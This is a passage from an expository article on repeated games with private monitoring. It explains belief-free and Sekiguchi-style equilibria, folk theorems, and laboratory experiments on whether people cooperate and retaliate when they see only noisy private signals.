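Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) call such equilibria belief-free in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. By their definition, each player's plan for the rest of the game must be a best reply to the other's after every pair of private records. This requirement is the every-history test, so a belief-free equilibrium passes it even though neither player can identify the history.

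This is possible in the partnership but not in hidden matching pennies, because in the partnership the hidden past affects a player's payoff only through what the other will do next. Each partner's plan can therefore make the other's best choice the same in every state. Repeated games always have a belief-free equilibrium, since the players can ignore all signals and play an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round.

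Passing the test requires that players often be indifferent between working and shirking. A partner who gets the same payoff from both has no reason to switch with probability 7.9 per cent after a bad signal, or to respond to the signal at all. If she also had a slight private preference for one action, she would follow it whatever the signal, and the other partner would then have no reason to work.

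The probabilities also have to match the discount factor. If *d* is 0.95 instead of 0.9, *x* must be 3.8 per cent. This is therefore not a Blackwell equilibrium, and neither is Kandori and Obara's. Cavounidis and colleagues find that requiring Blackwell equilibrium becomes more restrictive as monitoring gets worse, because randomisation matters more with public signals than with visible moves, and still more with private signals.

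Ely and colleagues also show that two states per player are enough to produce any payoffs that belief-free equilibria can achieve when players also see a public lottery. The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because in most other games these payoffs fall short of a folk theorem, even as the errors disappear.

### Starting with some doubt

Permanent punishment failed because a partner who saw a first bad signal was certain that the signal was wrong. In 1997 Tadashi Sekiguchi removed this certainty by having players randomise at the start. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) describes the idea as a mixture of two plans, working until the first bad signal and always shirking. A bad signal is then evidence that the other partner chose to shirk from the start.

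With *d* = 0.5 and an error rate of 10 per cent, each partner chooses the first plan with probability 0.74, which makes the other indifferent between the two plans. She should carry on working only if the probability that he is still working is at least 0.74. That probability is 0.87 after a good first signal, so she works, and 0.22 after a bad one, so she shirks. Even after a long run of good signals, one bad signal reduces it to at most 0.42. The profile is therefore an equilibrium, and each partner gets about 1.17.

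At *d* = 0.9 the same approach fails. A patient partner has more to gain from continued cooperation, so she is willing to work even if the probability that the other is still working is as low as 19 per cent. After a long run of good signals, she would therefore ignore a bad one. Sekiguchi solves this by dividing the rounds among separate games. With six games, the partners treat rounds 1, 7, 13 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 8, 14 and so on as another, and so forth. Each game then has an effective discount factor of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and the approach works again.

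When errors are rare, the partners can choose the number of games so that the effective discount factor is just above ⅓. They then almost always start by working, and each gets nearly 2. This equilibrium is not belief-free. If partner 2 has stopped working and partner 1 has not noticed, partner 1's plan to work is not optimal given the actual history, so the equilibrium fails the every-history test. It is still a sequential equilibrium, because her plan is the best she can do given her beliefs.

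### Talking, looking and waiting

The partners could also tell each other what they have seen. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, trace the difficulty with private signals to the players having no way to start a punishment together. Public announcements provide one. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, proved folk theorems for players who can announce their signals, under certain conditions on those signals. The announcements serve as the public record, and the players must be willing to make them truthfully. One way to make them willing is to keep each player's future payoff independent of what she reports about the others.

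Private information seems to have been a problem for real cartels. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz on cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins. The firms worked hard to make their sales known to one another, and used sales between members to transfer profits. But competition law often prohibits such exchanges, so economists also want to know what firms can achieve without them.

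Miyagawa and colleagues let players pay to see exactly what the others have just done, without anyone knowing they looked. As in Bagwell's game with a cost of looking, nobody pays to observe a player whose move is certain. Nobody would look in the belief-free equilibrium above either, because shirking is always one of a partner's best choices, so she has no use for the information. Miyagawa and colleagues still construct equilibria in which players look, and prove a folk theorem for any finite cost. The result holds even when the cost is high because patient players need to look only now and then.

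Other results don't require talking or looking. Matsushima extended the prisoner's dilemma result to independent signals that are barely informative by having players collect signals over many rounds before they respond, so *e* no longer has to be below ⅓. *The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) covers finite games with any number of players under a standard condition on payoffs, but only for signals that are almost always right.

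*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) contains the most general of these results for two players. It holds for almost all two-player games, without communication or a public lottery and even when signals are inaccurate, provided that each player's signal can take enough different values. The theorem establishes what very patient players could achieve in principle, but it does not provide a plan for two partners with a fixed discount factor and signals that take only two values.

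### Do people cooperate with private signals?

In the theory, cooperation with private signals requires carefully chosen probabilities or elaborate plans, so one might expect ordinary people to cooperate much less when signals are private.

Aoyagi and colleagues tested this with 206 people at New York University. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ended after each round with probability 0.1, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9. In one treatment, players saw each other's moves. In the other two, each move produced a signal that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Both players saw both signals in the public treatment, while in the private treatment each saw only the signal of the other's move. Average payoffs were the same in all three treatments, and each person took part in only one.

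| | Moves visible | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |

The first two rows cover the last four repeated games of each session, when players had experience. Players cooperated as much with private signals as with visible moves. Over all rounds, the cooperation rate with private signals was also not significantly different from the rate with public signals. First-round cooperation with private signals was 26 percentage points higher than Aoyagi and colleagues would expect in a game played only once, so a general willingness to cooperate does not explain that rate.

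Aoyagi and colleagues estimated which mixture of 15 simple plans best fitted people's choices. With visible moves, the most common plans were always defecting (31 per cent), tit-for-tat (18 per cent) and permanent punishment after one defection (12 per cent). With private signals, always defecting was still the most common (27 per cent), but hardly anyone punished permanently after a single bad signal. About 20 per cent kept a running count of good and bad signals and defected when it fell below zero. Another 10 per cent punished permanently, but only after three bad signals in a row.

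This pattern has something in common with Sekiguchi's equilibrium. Players met strangers, some of whom always defected, so a bad signal was evidence of defection. In the private treatment, 61 per cent of people cooperated in the first round. If a player then saw a bad signal, the probability that the other had defected was about 85 per cent. She therefore had good reason to become suspicious, unlike the partner who is certain that the other worked. But the common plans were more forgiving than Sekiguchi's, and Aoyagi and colleagues do not claim that people played his equilibrium.

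### Do they respond to signals as strongly as theory predicts?

Belief-free equilibrium makes a more precise prediction. Consider a simple version in which a player's choice depends only on her last signal. She works with probability *p* after a good signal and *q* after a bad one. In the partnership, by working now, the other gives up 1. This makes a good signal more likely by 1 − 2*e*, and so makes her more likely to work next round by (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − *q*). Her working is worth 3 to him, so he is indifferent if

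3*d*(1 − 2*e*)(*p* − *q*) = 1.

At *d* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, *p* − *q* must be 0.46. The players can choose how often to cooperate overall, but the difference between their reactions to good and bad signals is fixed. This difference must be larger when signals are less accurate, because a deviation is then less likely to produce a bad signal.

With the payoffs in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, the equilibrium difference is 0.29 when moves are visible and 0.37 with either kind of noisy signal. The actual averages were 0.35 with visible moves, 0.25 with public signals and 0.30 with private signals. People reacted less strongly when signals were noisy, although in equilibrium they would react more strongly.

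Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, found the same problem when they varied the accuracy of private signals. Half of their 224 participants at the University of Tokyo saw signals that were right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half saw signals that were right 70 per cent of the time. Each person played five repeated games, and each game had a 29/30 chance of continuing after every round.

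| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation overall | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Difference between the two | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Difference in a belief-free equilibrium | 0.235 | 0.470 |

These deviations affected what people could earn. Defecting once brought an extra 10 points in either treatment. If the other player reacted only to the latest signal, at the average rate, the defector lost about 15 points in the next round with accurate signals and about 6 with inaccurate ones. A selfish player should therefore always have defected when signals were inaccurate, but most people did not. Kayaba and colleagues suggest that people retaliate for reasons other than maximising their payoffs.

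Their estimates of individual plans differ from those of Aoyagi and colleagues. Their estimates included many plans in which a player reacts to the latest signal with some probability, and these accounted for 53 per cent of people with accurate signals and 59 per cent with inaccurate ones. Plans that wait for several bad signals accounted for 38 and 21 per cent. Aoyagi and colleagues had included only plans without randomness, so someone who forgave half of all bad signals at random could look like someone who was counting them. The experiments also differed in payoffs and length, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the estimation method.

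In both studies, people often forgave a bad signal. But few forgive at the rate that makes the other player indifferent. Among Kayaba and colleagues' participants, only 13 per cent followed a plan with roughly the right difference when signals were accurate, and 5 per cent when they were not.

### Comparing signals

If partners announce their private signals honestly, they may learn more from the two signals together than from either alone. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed that such announcements can support cooperation when the signals are more closely correlated after similar actions. For example, two firms' sales may rise and fall together while they charge the same price, and diverge if one undercuts the other.

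Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can use such correlation. They made both signals public, as if players had already reported them truthfully. In one treatment, the two signals always matched if both players had chosen the same action, and were independent otherwise. Two different signals therefore proved that one player had cooperated and the other had defected, and each player could tell from her own action who had defected. In the other treatment, the signals were always independent. In both treatments, each signal was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.8.

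With correlated signals, players can cooperate until the signals differ and then defect forever. This strategy is an equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least 0.54, and it never leads partners to punish each other by mistake. With independent signals, permanent punishment after a bad signal requires a continuation probability of at least 0.81, slightly higher than the one in the experiment. Bao and colleagues therefore expected more cooperation with correlated signals.

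They found none. In the last three of seven repeated games, the 136 participants whose choices they analysed cooperated 78 per cent of the time with correlated signals and 79 per cent with independent ones. Failure to understand the correlation does not explain this, since an estimated 56 per cent used plans that responded to whether the signals matched, and most of these punished permanently after the first mismatch. But some participants defected, so mismatches occurred and cooperation broke down. With correlated signals, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds, compared with 9 with independent signals.

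With independent signals, cooperation was not an equilibrium in theory, but an estimated 76 per cent of participants always cooperated. Someone who always defected against such a partner would have earned an average of 34 points per round instead of 26. Participants could chat for two minutes before each game, and Bao and colleagues suggest that this may have made them care more about each other. They also note that the continuation probability was very close to the level at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium. The experiment did not test either explanation separately, because everyone could chat and the continuation probability never changed.
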